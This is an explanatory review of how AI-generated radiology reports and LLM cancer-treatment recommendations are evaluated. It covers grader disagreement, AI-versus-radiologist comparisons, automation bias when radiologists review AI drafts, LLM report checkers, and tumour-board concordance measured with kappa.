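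CT is too strict a standard in one respect, since it reveals things that no X-ray reader could be expected to find. Neither the radiologists nor the best model reported any of the 59 cases of fluid around the heart. Using CT as the standard also restricts the test to patients whose doctors ordered a CT, who are sicker than most people who have a chest X-ray. Follow-up can bring in some patients who didn't have a CT and reveal a cancer that everyone missed, but months afterwards it may be hard to tell whether the tumour was visible on the original X-ray.

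### How often radiologists disagree

Radiologists differ considerably even in how they read the images. In the trade report *Generative AI Model Significantly Reduces Chest X-Ray Reading Time*, five radiologists reading chest X-rays without AI had sensitivities for abnormalities ranging from 54.2% to 80.7% and specificities from 84.9% to 93.4%. The same model could score poorly or very well depending on which of the five supplied the reference.

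Radiologists also disagree when grading AI drafts. In *TransXplainRRG* (2026), two radiologists used the same definitions to sort AI reports by risk, and chose the same category for 55% of them. Their kappa was 0.303, or 0.446 with partial credit for near agreement. Graders of MAIRA-X reports agreed moderately on a report's overall score, but differed widely over which sentences needed changing and which reports had omissions.

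The lowest agreement was in *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions* (Phadke, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), where independent radiologists rated the correctness of CT impressions on a three-point scale, with 40 cases rated twice. Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like kappa, was 0.03. This overstates their disagreement, because alpha tends to be low when nearly everything gets the top mark. Average marks were between 2.8 and 2.9 out of 3, so the raters must have agreed on most impressions. However, they did not agree on which impressions were faulty, which is the disagreement that matters for safety.

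A model's measured error rate therefore depends partly on who grades its reports. It helps to use several graders and to have them grade human reports too. Even then, a difference of two or three percentage points between AI and radiologists means little if the graders differ from one another by much more.

### AI and human reports side by side

In a blinded comparison, the graders do not know which reports came from a model. An early example is *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Chest Radiograph Interpretation in the Emergency Department* (Huang, Neill and colleagues, 2023). Emergency physicians rated reports on 500 chest X-rays and found the AI's reports about as accurate as those of the hospital's radiologists. Emergency physicians use these reports, but they are not the best judges of what a radiologist should have seen.

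Lim and colleagues ran a more demanding test. They had five models write reports from the X-rays alone for 478 patients who had come to a Seoul emergency department with fever or breathing symptoms. Three chest radiologists graded those reports and the original human-written ones in random order while viewing the X-rays, giving 1,434 ratings for each source.

| Source | Unacceptable, clinically significant miss | Acceptable with minor edits at most | Hallucination (narrow definition) | Clear language | Median length |
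|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 13.9% | 74.3% | 0.1% | 78.1% | 5 words |
| AIRead | 5.3% | 84.5% | 0.3% | 82.9% | 10 words |
| MedGemma | 16.8% | 71.4% | 5.4% | 69.7% | 275 words |
| MAIRA-2 | 24.5% | 65.6% | 17.4% | 78.4% | 19 words |
| MedVersa | 25.9% | 63.7% | 12.3% | 88.4% | 46 words |
| Lingshu | 43.0% | 41.1% | 11.0% | 88.0% | 32 words |

The two models with the clearest language had the most serious misses. Lingshu missed all nine pneumothoraces. Reviewers therefore can't assume that a clearly written draft is accurate.

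AIRead, a commercial model, did better than the radiologists, but the size of the difference is uncertain. During part of the study, a national strike left board-certified radiologists covering the emergency department on top of their usual work. Their reports had slightly more unacceptable misses than the residents' reports had before the strike (15.8% against 13.3%). But some radiologists may have seen the CT before finalising the X-ray report, which would have helped them. AIRead's maker, Soombit.ai, is among the authors' affiliations. The blinding was probably imperfect, because a grader who sees a five-word report beside a 275-word one can guess which a person wrote.

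The comparison with CT also shows that AIRead missed fewer lung opacities than radiologists did but made about twice as many commission errors, reporting opacities that were not there. Among 257 patients with a lung opacity, a hazy or solid white area that pneumonia, for example, can cause, AIRead's reports omitted it in 57 and the radiologists' in 101. Among the 221 without one, AIRead reported it anyway in 65 and the radiologists in 33. ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026) summarises another study in which AI reports were likewise more sensitive and less specific than radiologists' for abnormalities that needed attention. A single acceptability score does not show this trade-off, which determines what the reviewing radiologist should look for. The trade-off may be worthwhile in an emergency department, since omissions are harder for a reviewer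 to catch, but in screening, where most people are healthy, it would produce many false alarms.

### A review of 101 studies

In September, Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026) tried to combine all these tests into one estimate and concluded that this is not yet possible. Their review, *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, included 101 peer-reviewed studies published up to 15 May 2026, drawn from five databases. Chest X-ray accounted for 36, CT for 11 and MRI for 10, and the rest covered ultrasound, endoscopy, pathology and other sources. Sixty-eight were retrospective or purely technical, and only five were prospective or set in real-world practice. In 66, the model generated its text without a clinician taking part.

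Automatic scores such as BLEU and ROUGE were common. Only 36 studies reported at least one outcome of clinical interest, such as a human evaluation, an error rate or the time taken. Huang, Zhu and Ni selected 21 as having results a clinician could interpret.

They judged none of the 101 studies to be at low risk of bias, the risk that a study's design pushed its result in one direction. Fifteen were at moderate risk, 72 at high risk and 14 at serious risk. Among the 68 technical studies, 61 had a high risk from inadequate or unclear blinding. All 68 handled failed outputs poorly. If a model returns nothing usable for one scan in twenty and the study drops those scans without saying so, the published score overstates how well the model would perform in a hospital.

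The lack of any low-risk ratings is slightly weaker evidence of poor quality than it looks. For the other 33 studies, the reviewers used a standard tool for non-randomised research and rated all of them "moderate" in three categories. Under that tool's usual rule, a study's overall rating can be no better than its worst category, so none of the 33 could have been rated low risk. For the 68, the reviewers used their own checklist, which they acknowledge has not been formally validated. The judgement that this literature is weak seems right given how few of the studies were prospective, but the ratings do little to separate the better studies from the worse ones.

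The reviewers could not do a meta-analysis, which pools results from several studies, because no two studies had measured the same outcome on a similar task and published usable data. Some studies counted individual ratings, others counted cases that half a panel preferred, and many did not say what they were counting. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for expert acceptance, blinded preference, safety and workload. The reports may still be good, because these ratings describe only the strength of the evidence.

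The review highlights two comparisons, both on chest X-rays. In one, *Diagnostic Accuracy and Clinical Value of a Domain-specific Multimodal Generative AI Model* (Hong, Ham and colleagues, 2025), four radiologists said whether they would endorse each report as their own without changes. They accepted 70.5% of the domain-specific model's reports, 73.3% of those written by radiologists and 29.6% of those by GPT-4Vision, a general-purpose model. The percentages are based on 8,580 ratings, but the sample is only 2,145 X-rays.

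The same four radiologists also ranked the three reports on each X-ray, and put the specialised model's first 60.0% of the time. The radiologists' reports were slightly ahead on acceptance but the model's were well ahead on ranking, so a manufacturer could quote either result. Acceptance rates from one study also do not carry over to another. Lim and colleagues' graders would have used only 43.5% of the human reports without changes, compared with 73.3% when Hong and colleagues asked a similar question.

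Huang, Zhu and Ni add that the model in this comparison had slightly more false negatives than the radiologists (18.5% against 17.8%) and more false positives (11.3% against 9.7%). However, they give two different counts for the model's false positives, 971 and 1,527 out of 8,580, and only 971 matches the percentage. The abstract by Hong and colleagues gives neither count, so these error rates deserve less confidence than the acceptance figures.

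The review also reports the other comparison, by Tanno and colleagues (2025). At least half of the raters considered the AI report equivalent to the clinician's or better in 233 of 300 cases (77.7%) in one dataset and 170 of 303 (56.1%) in another. These figures count a tie as a success for the model. Most raters preferred the clinician's report in the remaining cases, which made up 22.3% of the first dataset and 43.9% of the second. That share roughly doubled when the same system was used on different patients and reports, which is a strong argument for testing it locally. Both the AI's and the clinicians' reports contained clinically significant errors.

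### CT, MRI and impressions

Results for chest X-rays are weak evidence of how well AI drafts reports on other scans. A chest X-ray is one or two images, and many reports on it follow a template. A CT scan can have hundreds of images, and its report is longer, with more measurements, incidental findings and comparisons with earlier scans, so a draft can leave out more and a reviewer has more to check.

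Of the 21 studies Huang, Zhu and Ni selected, four had a model write reports from chest X-ray images, one from CT images and none from MRI images. The four MRI studies tested easier tasks, such as drafting an impression from a radiologist's written findings or putting existing text into a standard structure.

The metrics are less developed too. According to *RadMatch*, existing CT benchmarks contain only ratings of whole reports, so they cannot show whether a metric counts errors correctly. *CTest-Metric* (2026) compared eight metrics with expert ratings of 175 CT reports, chosen because the metrics disagreed most on them. These reports best separate good metrics from bad ones, but they cannot show how well a metric does on ordinary reports.

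When a model drafts an impression, it usually works from the radiologist's written findings, not from the scan. In *Exploring the Role of AI in Enhancing Nuclear Medicine Report Impressions* (2026), Khatami, Abbaspour-Raddakheli and colleagues compared 100 impressions by ChatGPT-4o with 100 by trainees for PET/CT scans, which show both anatomy and metabolic activity. Specialists who did not know the source of each impression rated 92% of ChatGPT-4o's and 91% of the trainees' as correct. They saw no images, and "correct" meant consistent with the trainee's findings, so if the trainee had overlooked a tumour, an impression that also left it out would still have been rated correct.

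Phadke and colleagues compared three impressions for each of 200 cancer CT reports: the radiologist's original, one from GPT-4.1, and one from a model that the company Rad AI had trained on two to five years of the same radiologists' reports. Independent radiologists liked the original and the Rad AI version about equally, and strongly preferred both to GPT-4.1's. They rated GPT-4.1's impressions as more complete and at least as correct, but disliked their length, which averaged 75 words against 41 for the originals. Oncologists, who act on these reports, had no significant preference. Rad AI funded the study and employed several of its authors. A larger problem is that reviewers in a preference test can favor a familiar style as much as a sound conclusion.

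Shorter or better-liked AI impressions may not save time. In one study in the review, radiologists took longer than their own baseline to edit an AI impression.

Both general-purpose models were ageing by the time these results appeared. The PET/CT reports dated from late 2024, and GPT-4.1 was nearly a year old when the journal accepted the CT study. Studies in this field often test older models. *Trends and Trajectories in the Rise of Large Language Models in Radiology* (Al Zaabi, Alshibli and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 67 studies from 2022 to 2024 and found that GPT-4 was the most common model and that 79% of the studies came from a single centre. A newer model may well find more, but its reports may also differ in length and in how they express doubt, and graders respond to both. A hospital needs results for the version it intends to install, tested on its own scans and in its own reporting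 style.

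## Do radiologists catch the errors in AI drafts?

The doctor who ordered an X-ray normally acts on an AI draft only after a radiologist has edited and signed it. The safety of the signed report depends heavily on what share of the draft's errors the radiologist catches, but researchers have mostly measured how much time drafts save and whether signed reports are as good as before. The closest figures come from experiments in which some of the AI output was known to be wrong. Readers in those experiments corrected or rejected from about 20% to about 90% of the errors.

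### How the review works

At Northwestern, a radiologist who wants to use the AI draft selects a template containing it, compares the text with the image, corrects any errors and signs the report. Huang and colleagues liken this to a senior radiologist checking a trainee's report. One difference is that the senior radiologist can ask the trainee to explain a finding.

A radiologist can look at the image before or after reading the draft. Radiologists who look first form an independent opinion, so they will easily notice if the draft leaves out a nodule they saw, but the draft then saves them typing and little of the time spent examining the image. Those who read the draft first check each sentence against the image, which is a good way to find commission errors but doesn't draw their attention to omitted findings. Huang and colleagues recorded how long each report took, but not whether the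 radiologists looked at the image or read the draft first.

### The Northwestern study

The study ran from November 2023 to April 2024. It compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported using the model's drafts with 11,980 that they had reported just before they started using the model. Twelve radiologists read the 9,791 chest X-rays and 15 read the other 2,189.

Average documentation time fell 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. The margin of error on that 29-second saving was 21.5 seconds, so the true saving could be anywhere from 8 to 51 seconds. Radiologists who did not use the model showed no change over the same period, so a general speed-up is unlikely to explain the saving.

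Peer reviewers then graded 800 signed reports, half of them written with an AI draft, without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in clinical accuracy or text quality. Omissions and extraneous content were also about equally common in both groups. This is reassuring, but the reviewers agreed only fairly well, and inconsistent grades can hide a real difference.

The number of addenda, 17 with the model and 16 without it, is weaker evidence. By a rough calculation, counts this small are compatible with drafts either halving or doubling the rate of addenda. A mistake also leads to an addendum only if somebody notices it.

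None of these results shows what share of draft errors radiologists catch, because the peer reviewers graded the signed reports and not the drafts behind them. Suppose that 5% of signed reports contained an error and that radiologists introduced none themselves. That could happen if 10% of the drafts had an error and radiologists caught half of those errors, or if 25% had one and radiologists caught 80%.

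The amount of editing also does not show whether radiologists catch errors. The median word error rate was 0.31 for chest X-rays and 0.63 for others, but rephrasing a normal report raises this rate, while deleting a single "no" to correct a missed pneumothorax barely changes it. The hospital logged every draft, so reviewers could in principle grade the originals. Huang and colleagues suggest having two radiologists read each X-ray, which would allow a comparison between an edited draft and an independent report.

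In the shadow test, the pneumothorax alarm went off for 78 of the 97,651 X-rays, and the radiologist's final report confirmed a pneumothorax in 56 of those cases. The alarm detected 24 of its 33 target cases. In eight of the nine it missed, the radiologist had described the pneumothorax as small, suspected or uncertain, while the AI draft reported no significant pneumothorax.

Radiologists appear to have outperformed the model in those cases, but it is unclear whether they had seen the drafts. The signed report was also the reference standard, so a pneumothorax that both the model and the radiologist missed would not appear in the results.

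The alarm may be more useful for catching human errors and delays. It was ready a median of 24 seconds after the X-ray, while radiologists notified the clinical team after a median of 24.5 minutes. One patient with a large pneumothorax went home from the emergency department because the preliminary reading had missed it, and the hospital called the patient back six hours later. Another patient's pneumothorax went unnoticed for 11 hours, until their oxygen level fell sharply.

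The Northwestern group has since extended the approach to CT. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* (2025) describes a study of 52,230 scans that again compared model-assisted reports with reports from just before, so it is again hard to separate the drafts' errors from the radiologists' corrections.

### Faster reports in smaller studies

In a reader study separate from their comparison of report acceptance, Hong and colleagues had five radiologists report 758 chest X-rays, first without drafts and then with drafts from AIRead. Average reading time fell from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds, according to AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study*. In a subset of 258 X-rays, sensitivity for abnormalities of the pleura (the lining around the lungs) rose from 77.7% to 87.4%. Because the session with drafts always came second, practice may explain some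 of the improvement.

The drafts also made the radiologists' results more alike. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study: Generative AI Model Reduces CXR Reading Time by 42 Percent* reports sensitivities of 54.2% to 80.7% without drafts and 71.1% to 80.8% with them. Specificities were 84.9% to 93.4% without drafts and 85.2% to 87.3% with them. The least sensitive reader must therefore have gained at least 16.9 percentage points in sensitivity, but the most specific reader must have lost at least 6.1 points in specificity, and so reported more findings that were not there.

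For example, three of the five radiologists initially reported a nodule on one X-ray. The AI draft described "scattered pulmonary granulomatous calcifications", which are usually harmless scars. When shown the draft, four radiologists adopted its terminology and only one still specifically mentioned a nodule. This improved the reports if the draft was right, but if it was wrong, it led two radiologists to drop a finding they had made on their own.

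Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports* describes a radiologist who distrusted the drafts throughout and became slower with them. If this was the fifth radiologist, their caution may have had a drawback too.

Hong and colleagues later tested a different model on 756 chest X-rays, again with five radiologists. Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025) reports that drafts cut reading time from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds. The share of drafts that radiologists accepted without edits rose from 54.6% to 60.2% during the study. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* says the researchers interpret this as growing confidence. The acceptance rate doesn't show whether the radiologists had learned when to trust the model or had started checking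 less.

*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra et al., 2024) came closer to measuring detection. The researchers used GPT-4 to write simulated drafts for 20 chest CTs and planted one to three errors in half of them. One radiologist and two residents edited either a draft or a standard template for a normal scan. The median time was 573 seconds with the template and 435 with the draft. An independent radiologist found an average of 0.38 clinically significant errors per report with the template and 0.27 with the draft.

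That works out at about eight errors in 30 reports against eleven in 29, too few to show that drafts are safer or even equally safe. The researchers knew where the planted errors were but did not report how many the readers caught. Several of the researchers worked part-time for a company that develops radiology AI.

Two other studies used conventional image-recognition software to fill in a structured report. They are relevant because the radiologist's task is similar, although there is less free text to check.

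In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists in Singapore reported the same 1,054 chest X-rays without AI and, at least four weeks later, with it. The median time from opening an X-ray to finalising its report fell from two minutes to 32 seconds. For X-rays that the software classed as normal, it fell to 12 seconds. The two sessions used different systems to record the time, and the radiologists had to use the reporting tool in the second, so how much time AI saved is uncertain.

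The radiologists removed at least one AI finding in 46.7% of cases and added one in 3.1%. Sridharan and colleagues regard this as evidence of active oversight, and it does show that the radiologists were not simply approving everything. However, the large difference between the two figures could mean that the software produced many false findings and few omissions, or that the radiologists were much better at spotting false findings than omissions. The study did not assess accuracy, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

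Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy in *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*. Six residents and two medical students in Aachen reported 35 bedside chest X-rays as free text, in an empty template, and in a template prefilled by AI. Average times were 88, 37 and 25 seconds, so the template saved 51 seconds and the AI another 12. Agreement with a panel of six experts (kappa) was 0.58 for free text, 0.60 with the empty template and 0.71 with the prefilled one.

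The AI alone scored 0.81, so on average the readers' edits made its answers worse, which is the other way review can fail. The researchers had told the readers that the software was a "work in progress" and might make mistakes. EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Chest Radiograph Reporting*, which covers the version published in *Radiology* in 2026, adds that six of the eight readers had little trust in the AI. The AI was trained on X-rays from the same hospital, so its advantage might be smaller elsewhere.

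### What happens when the AI is wrong

The best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology is by Dratsch and colleagues, and Sánchez describes it in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. For each one, they saw a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

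When the AI's suggestion was correct, readers at all three experience levels chose the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers chose the right rating 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced readers 24.8% and very experienced readers 45.5%. The percentages for wrong suggestions are in effect error detection rates, because readers who chose the right rating had rejected the AI's.

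The experiment's results do not carry over directly to AI drafts. The AI was simulated, and it was wrong in 30% of the test cases, far more often than systems in clinical use. That might have made readers more suspicious than they would be in practice, but they might also have been less careful because no patient depended on the answer. BI-RADS ratings also involve fine judgements, and an invented pneumothorax in a draft may be easier to reject than a rating one step too high. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice can mislead experienced radiologists, but poor evidence of how often it does so at work.

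Findings that the AI misses may be the greater danger. In a study published in July 2026, ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the set included 14 cases in which the AI missed the cancer. On those cases, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking suggests a reason, as the readers looked less often and for less time when the AI had not marked the cancer (AuntMinnie, *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*).

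*Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025) reports similar results for chest X-rays, though with only three radiologists. Two accepted 8.3% of the AI's false marks and the third accepted 66.7%. When the AI had missed something, they accepted the omission in 33.3%, 41.7% and 75.0% of cases. All three accepted omissions more often than false marks, and their rates varied widely. A hospital that reports an average detection rate could have one radiologist who catches nearly all of the AI's errors and another who catches very few.

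When AI is more accurate, its remaining errors may also be harder to catch. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) describes a study of 30 readers and 120 chest X-rays in which a more accurate AI improved the readers' performance but made them more likely to accept its suggestions.

There is less evidence on errors in generated text. For *RadMatch*, four radiologists looked for planted errors in reports. In reports with five to seven, they recorded an average of 4.2, or roughly 60% to 84% of the number planted. They had no other task, and they were annotating text for a benchmark rather than signing reports on patients. They considered 71% of the planted hallucinations clinically insignificant, though the researchers had intended every planted error to matter. They rarely raised false alarms, recording only three errors in 32 readings of reports with none planted.

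In *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026), one radiologist checked 100 generated chest X-ray reports against the images and found clinically significant errors in eight. Two weeks later, the same radiologist rechecked them with the model's reasoning shown and found errors in the same eight and three more. If all 11 reports were in fact faulty, the first check caught at most 73% of the faulty reports, because both checks could have missed others.

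| Test | What was wrong | Share corrected or rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Suggested mammogram rating | 19.8% to 45.5%, rising with experience |
| British mammography study | Cancer the AI missed | 39% (71% without AI) |
| *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* | False mark on a chest X-ray | 33.3%, 91.7% and 91.7% |
| *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* | Finding the AI missed on a chest X-ray | 25.0%, 58.3% and 66.7% |
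| *RadMatch* | Five to seven errors planted in a report | Roughly 60% to 84% |
| *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* | Generated chest X-ray report | At most 73%, if all 11 errors were real |

The rows are not directly comparable because the tasks and the definitions of success differ. None comes from radiologists editing and signing generated drafts during a normal shift. Such a test would need drafts with known errors, and a way to keep any errors the radiologist missed from reaching a patient's doctor.

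### Looking at the image first

The simplest remedy is for radiologists to form an opinion before they see the draft. Sánchez recommends this for AI advice in general, but as a proposal rather than a finding.

Breast screening provides some indirect support. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a programme in which two radiologists read each mammogram before the AI result could affect the decision. If they saw no reason to recall the woman but the AI flagged the mammogram, an arbitrator reviewed it. This extra review found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women, with few additional recalls. But the programme both put the human reading first and added a check, so it does not show how much the order mattered.

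Reporting software could hide the draft until the radiologist has noted the main findings. This would probably use up some of the 29 seconds saved at Northwestern, and it would not help when both the radiologist and the model miss a finding.

### Marking doubtful sentences

Another idea is to direct attention to the parts of a draft that are most likely to be wrong. *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (2025) tests a way to estimate this. The software asks a model the same question several times, with settings that allow its answers to vary, and groups the answers by meaning. It then calculates the entropy of the groups:

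H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, and the base of the logarithm only sets the unit. If a model answers "no pneumothorax" ten times out of ten, H is 0. If it answers "no" seven times and "yes" three times, H is 0.88, close to the maximum of 1 for two groups. A high value suggests the model is guessing.

The method cannot catch an error that the model makes consistently, because ten identical wrong answers also give an H of 0. Omissions are also hard to catch, since a missing finding leaves no sentence to mark unless the software checks for that finding specifically. The study tested whether filtering improves the accuracy of a model's answers, not whether it helps a radiologist review a report. Radiologists might also start skimming the unmarked sentences.

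In Acosta and colleagues' study, the software highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, whether or not it was correct. This makes an invented finding easy to locate but doesn't help radiologists notice a finding that the draft omits.

When shown the model's reasoning, the radiologist found 11 faulty reports instead of eight, but the median review time rose from 24.5 to 42.5 seconds. That 18-second increase is more than the time drafts saved in Hong and colleagues' reader study. The radiologist was seeing the reports for the second time, which may account for some of the improvement.

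Other evidence suggests that explanations do not stop wrong AI output from misleading clinicians. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* cites a randomised study in which systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 to 11.3 percentage points, and explanations did not reduce the harm. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a test with six radiologists and 200 mammograms, in which researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. The researchers also tried adding heatmaps of the areas behind each rating, but the radiologists still followed wrong ratings.

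Training alone does not appear to be enough either. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received LLM advice with planted errors reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

### A second model as checker

An LLM can also check a report before the radiologist signs it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test covered here, in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*. They collected 95,582 X-ray, CT and MRI reports from a hospital in Kunming, China. Junior radiologists had drafted the reports and senior radiologists had reviewed them, much as a radiologist would review an AI draft. Even so, 4.6% contained an error visible in the text, such as "left" instead of "right" or a conclusion that contradicted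 the findings. That figure includes trivial errors such as wrong numbering and ambiguous punctuation.

The LLM Qwen3 flagged 99% of the faulty reports, and 90% of its flags were correct. On 300 reports that all contained errors, it found and correctly classified 96% of the individual errors. Three radiologists found and correctly classified 45% to 67%, and took about ten times as long. The comparison is somewhat harsh on the radiologists, because errors they noticed but misclassified counted as failures.

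Other checkers would raise many more false alarms. In *RadCoT*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) estimated the results for a checker that flags 75% of faulty reports and 9% of sound ones. If 20 reports in every 1,000 contained an error, it would flag 15 of them and miss five, but also flag about 88 sound reports. Only 14.5% of its flags would be correct, so radiologists may soon stop taking them seriously.

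Repeated checks can reduce this problem. In *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) checked 1,000 reports using three passes. The number of reports that needed human review fell from 192 to 88, and the share of flags that were correct more than doubled, without a loss of detection.

All three studies checked only text. If a draft describes clear lungs in a patient with a pneumothorax, and its conclusion is also normal, a text checker will find no inconsistency. Language models are generally good at writing consistent text, so these checkers seem better suited to catching human slips than the most dangerous errors in AI drafts.

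A checker that analyses the image could do more by comparing its own findings with the radiologist's report and raising an alert only when they differ. The Northwestern pneumothorax alarm offers some support for this, since it flagged cases in which care had been delayed. But an image checker needs to make different mistakes from the drafting model. If both miss the same faint nodule, their agreement could make the radiologist more confident in a wrong report.

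### Professional advice

Some advice from radiology societies is very general. In *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, the Radiological Society of North America responds to the Dratsch experiment by calling for careful consideration of how people and machines interact. According to Sridharan and colleagues, the European Society of Thoracic Imaging emphasises fitting AI into a department's existing workflow. Neither piece of advice covers whether a radiologist should read the image first or what detection rate a hospital should expect.

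*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, a review article rather than a society guideline, recommends that a radiologist always have final supervision and be able to override the AI, that staff learn how these systems fail, and that hospitals keep monitoring performance. It also warns that trainees are especially vulnerable, because an AI alert can take away their chance to examine an image unprompted. For text checkers, Li and colleagues recommend that a radiologist decide whether each flag is correct.

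*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, an October 2026 review with practical guidelines for sonographers, acknowledges that the evidence for such advice can be indirect. Its experimental evidence on automation bias comes from mammography, chest X-rays and pathology. No comparable experiment has given sonographers deliberately wrong AI suggestions during a live scan.

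## How is AI advice on cancer treatment tested?

Researchers usually test AI treatment recommendations by comparing them with a tumour board's decisions, because there is no image to check them against. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies with 3,845 patients in total, and 29 of the studies made this comparison.

Researchers usually summarise cases that a tumour board has already discussed, leaving out the board's decision. They give each summary to an LLM, which either picks from a fixed list of treatments or writes a plan that specialists then sort into categories. Concordance is the share of cases in which the model's recommendation matches the board's.

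### Correcting for chance

Concordance can be high simply because one treatment is common. If a board recommends chemotherapy for 80% of its patients, a model that recommends chemotherapy for everyone will match it 80% of the time without reading a single case. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (po − pe)/(1 − pe)

Here po is the observed agreement, and pe is the agreement expected if the model and the board chose independently, each keeping its usual mix of treatments. Kappa is therefore how far the observed agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the most it could exceed chance.

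Suppose the model and the board each recommend chemotherapy in 80% of cases and one alternative in the rest, and they agree in 80% of cases. By chance, both would choose chemotherapy in 64% of cases (0.8 × 0.8) and the alternative in 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so the agreement expected by chance (pe) is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.375. If each had recommended chemotherapy in half of cases, the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.60. A model that recommends chemotherapy for everyone gets a kappa of 0.

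*Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* compared the recommendations of four LLMs with those of a multidisciplinary board for 107 patients at a South Korean hospital. The options were surgery, chemotherapy, radiation, surveillance and further tests. GPT-4o did best on its first answers, matching the board in 78 cases (kappa 0.434), while the other three models matched it in 73, 72 and 52. The board had chosen chemotherapy for 77 patients, so recommending chemotherapy for everyone would have matched more of its decisions than any model except GPT-4o.

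A model can have a respectable kappa and still make a dangerous pattern of errors. In *AI-assisted tumor board decision-making in pancreatic oncology*, Mergen, Busch and colleagues (2026) gave LLaMA 3.3 the records of 42 newly diagnosed patients in Munich and asked it to choose between surgery, neoadjuvant chemotherapy (given first, usually in the hope of operating later) and palliative treatment. With the best prompts it matched the board in 78.6% of cases, and the published counts give a kappa of about 0.60. Yet it did not choose neoadjuvant chemotherapy for any of the seven patients for whom the board wanted it. It assigned two to immediate surgery and five to palliative treatment, which could have deprived those five of a chance of cure.

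Once the prompt included worked examples, the model found all three neoadjuvant patients among the 30 cases left for testing, but it also put 12 other patients in that category, and overall accuracy fell to 56.7%.

Results for each treatment are therefore more informative than one overall figure. In the South Korean study, F1 scores were 0.62 to 0.84 for chemotherapy but only 0.40 to 0.52 for surgery, which, unlike chemotherapy, cannot be stopped partway through.

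### From 27% to 95%

Published match rates vary widely. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the lowest rates cited here in *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma treatment*. They used a national registry of Korean patients with newly diagnosed liver cancer to compare advice from three LLMs with the treatment each patient received, which may differ from what a board advised. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report the highest rate in *Large Language Model Versus Multidisciplinary Team*, which compared ChatGPT-5.2 with a pancreatic cancer board in Leshan, China.

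In *Analysis of Large Language Model Decision Making* (2026), Buonaiuto, Caltavituro and colleagues tested GPT-4o on two groups of Italian patients with early breast cancer. They asked the model whether each patient needed chemotherapy as well as hormone treatment, first without and then with the result of a genomic test that estimates the risk of recurrence.

| Study | Cancer and number of patients | Model | Match | Kappa |
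|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Liver, 13,614 | Claude 3.5, ChatGPT 4o, Gemini 2.0 | 26.8%, 31.1%, 32.7% | Not reported |
| *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* | Bile duct and pancreas, 107 | GPT-4o, first answer | 72.9% | 0.43 |
| Buonaiuto and colleagues | Breast, 607 and 237 | GPT-4o before the genomic test | 68%, 70% | 0.38, 0.40 |
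| Buonaiuto and colleagues | Same patients | GPT-4o after the genomic test | 93%, 90% | 0.81, 0.74 |
| *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* | Bowel, 300 | MedGemma 27B without guidelines, two settings | 70.3%, 73.5% | 0.57, 0.61 |
| *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* | Same patients | Gemini 2.5 with guidelines | 85.0% | 0.79 |
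| Mergen and colleagues | Pancreas, 42 | LLaMA 3.3 70B | 78.6% | 0.60 (calculated) |
| Liu and colleagues | Pancreas, 125 | ChatGPT-5.2 | 95.2% | Not reported |

Much of this variation comes from how researchers select the cases. GPT-5.2 matched the board in 68.2% of cases in the South Korean study and 95.2% in Leshan, although both studies used five broad categories. The South Korean researchers included 107 of 113 consecutive cases. In Leshan, Liu and colleagues included only the 125 of 269 cases that had complete information, and did not record why they excluded the rest. They acknowledge that this selection probably inflated the result.

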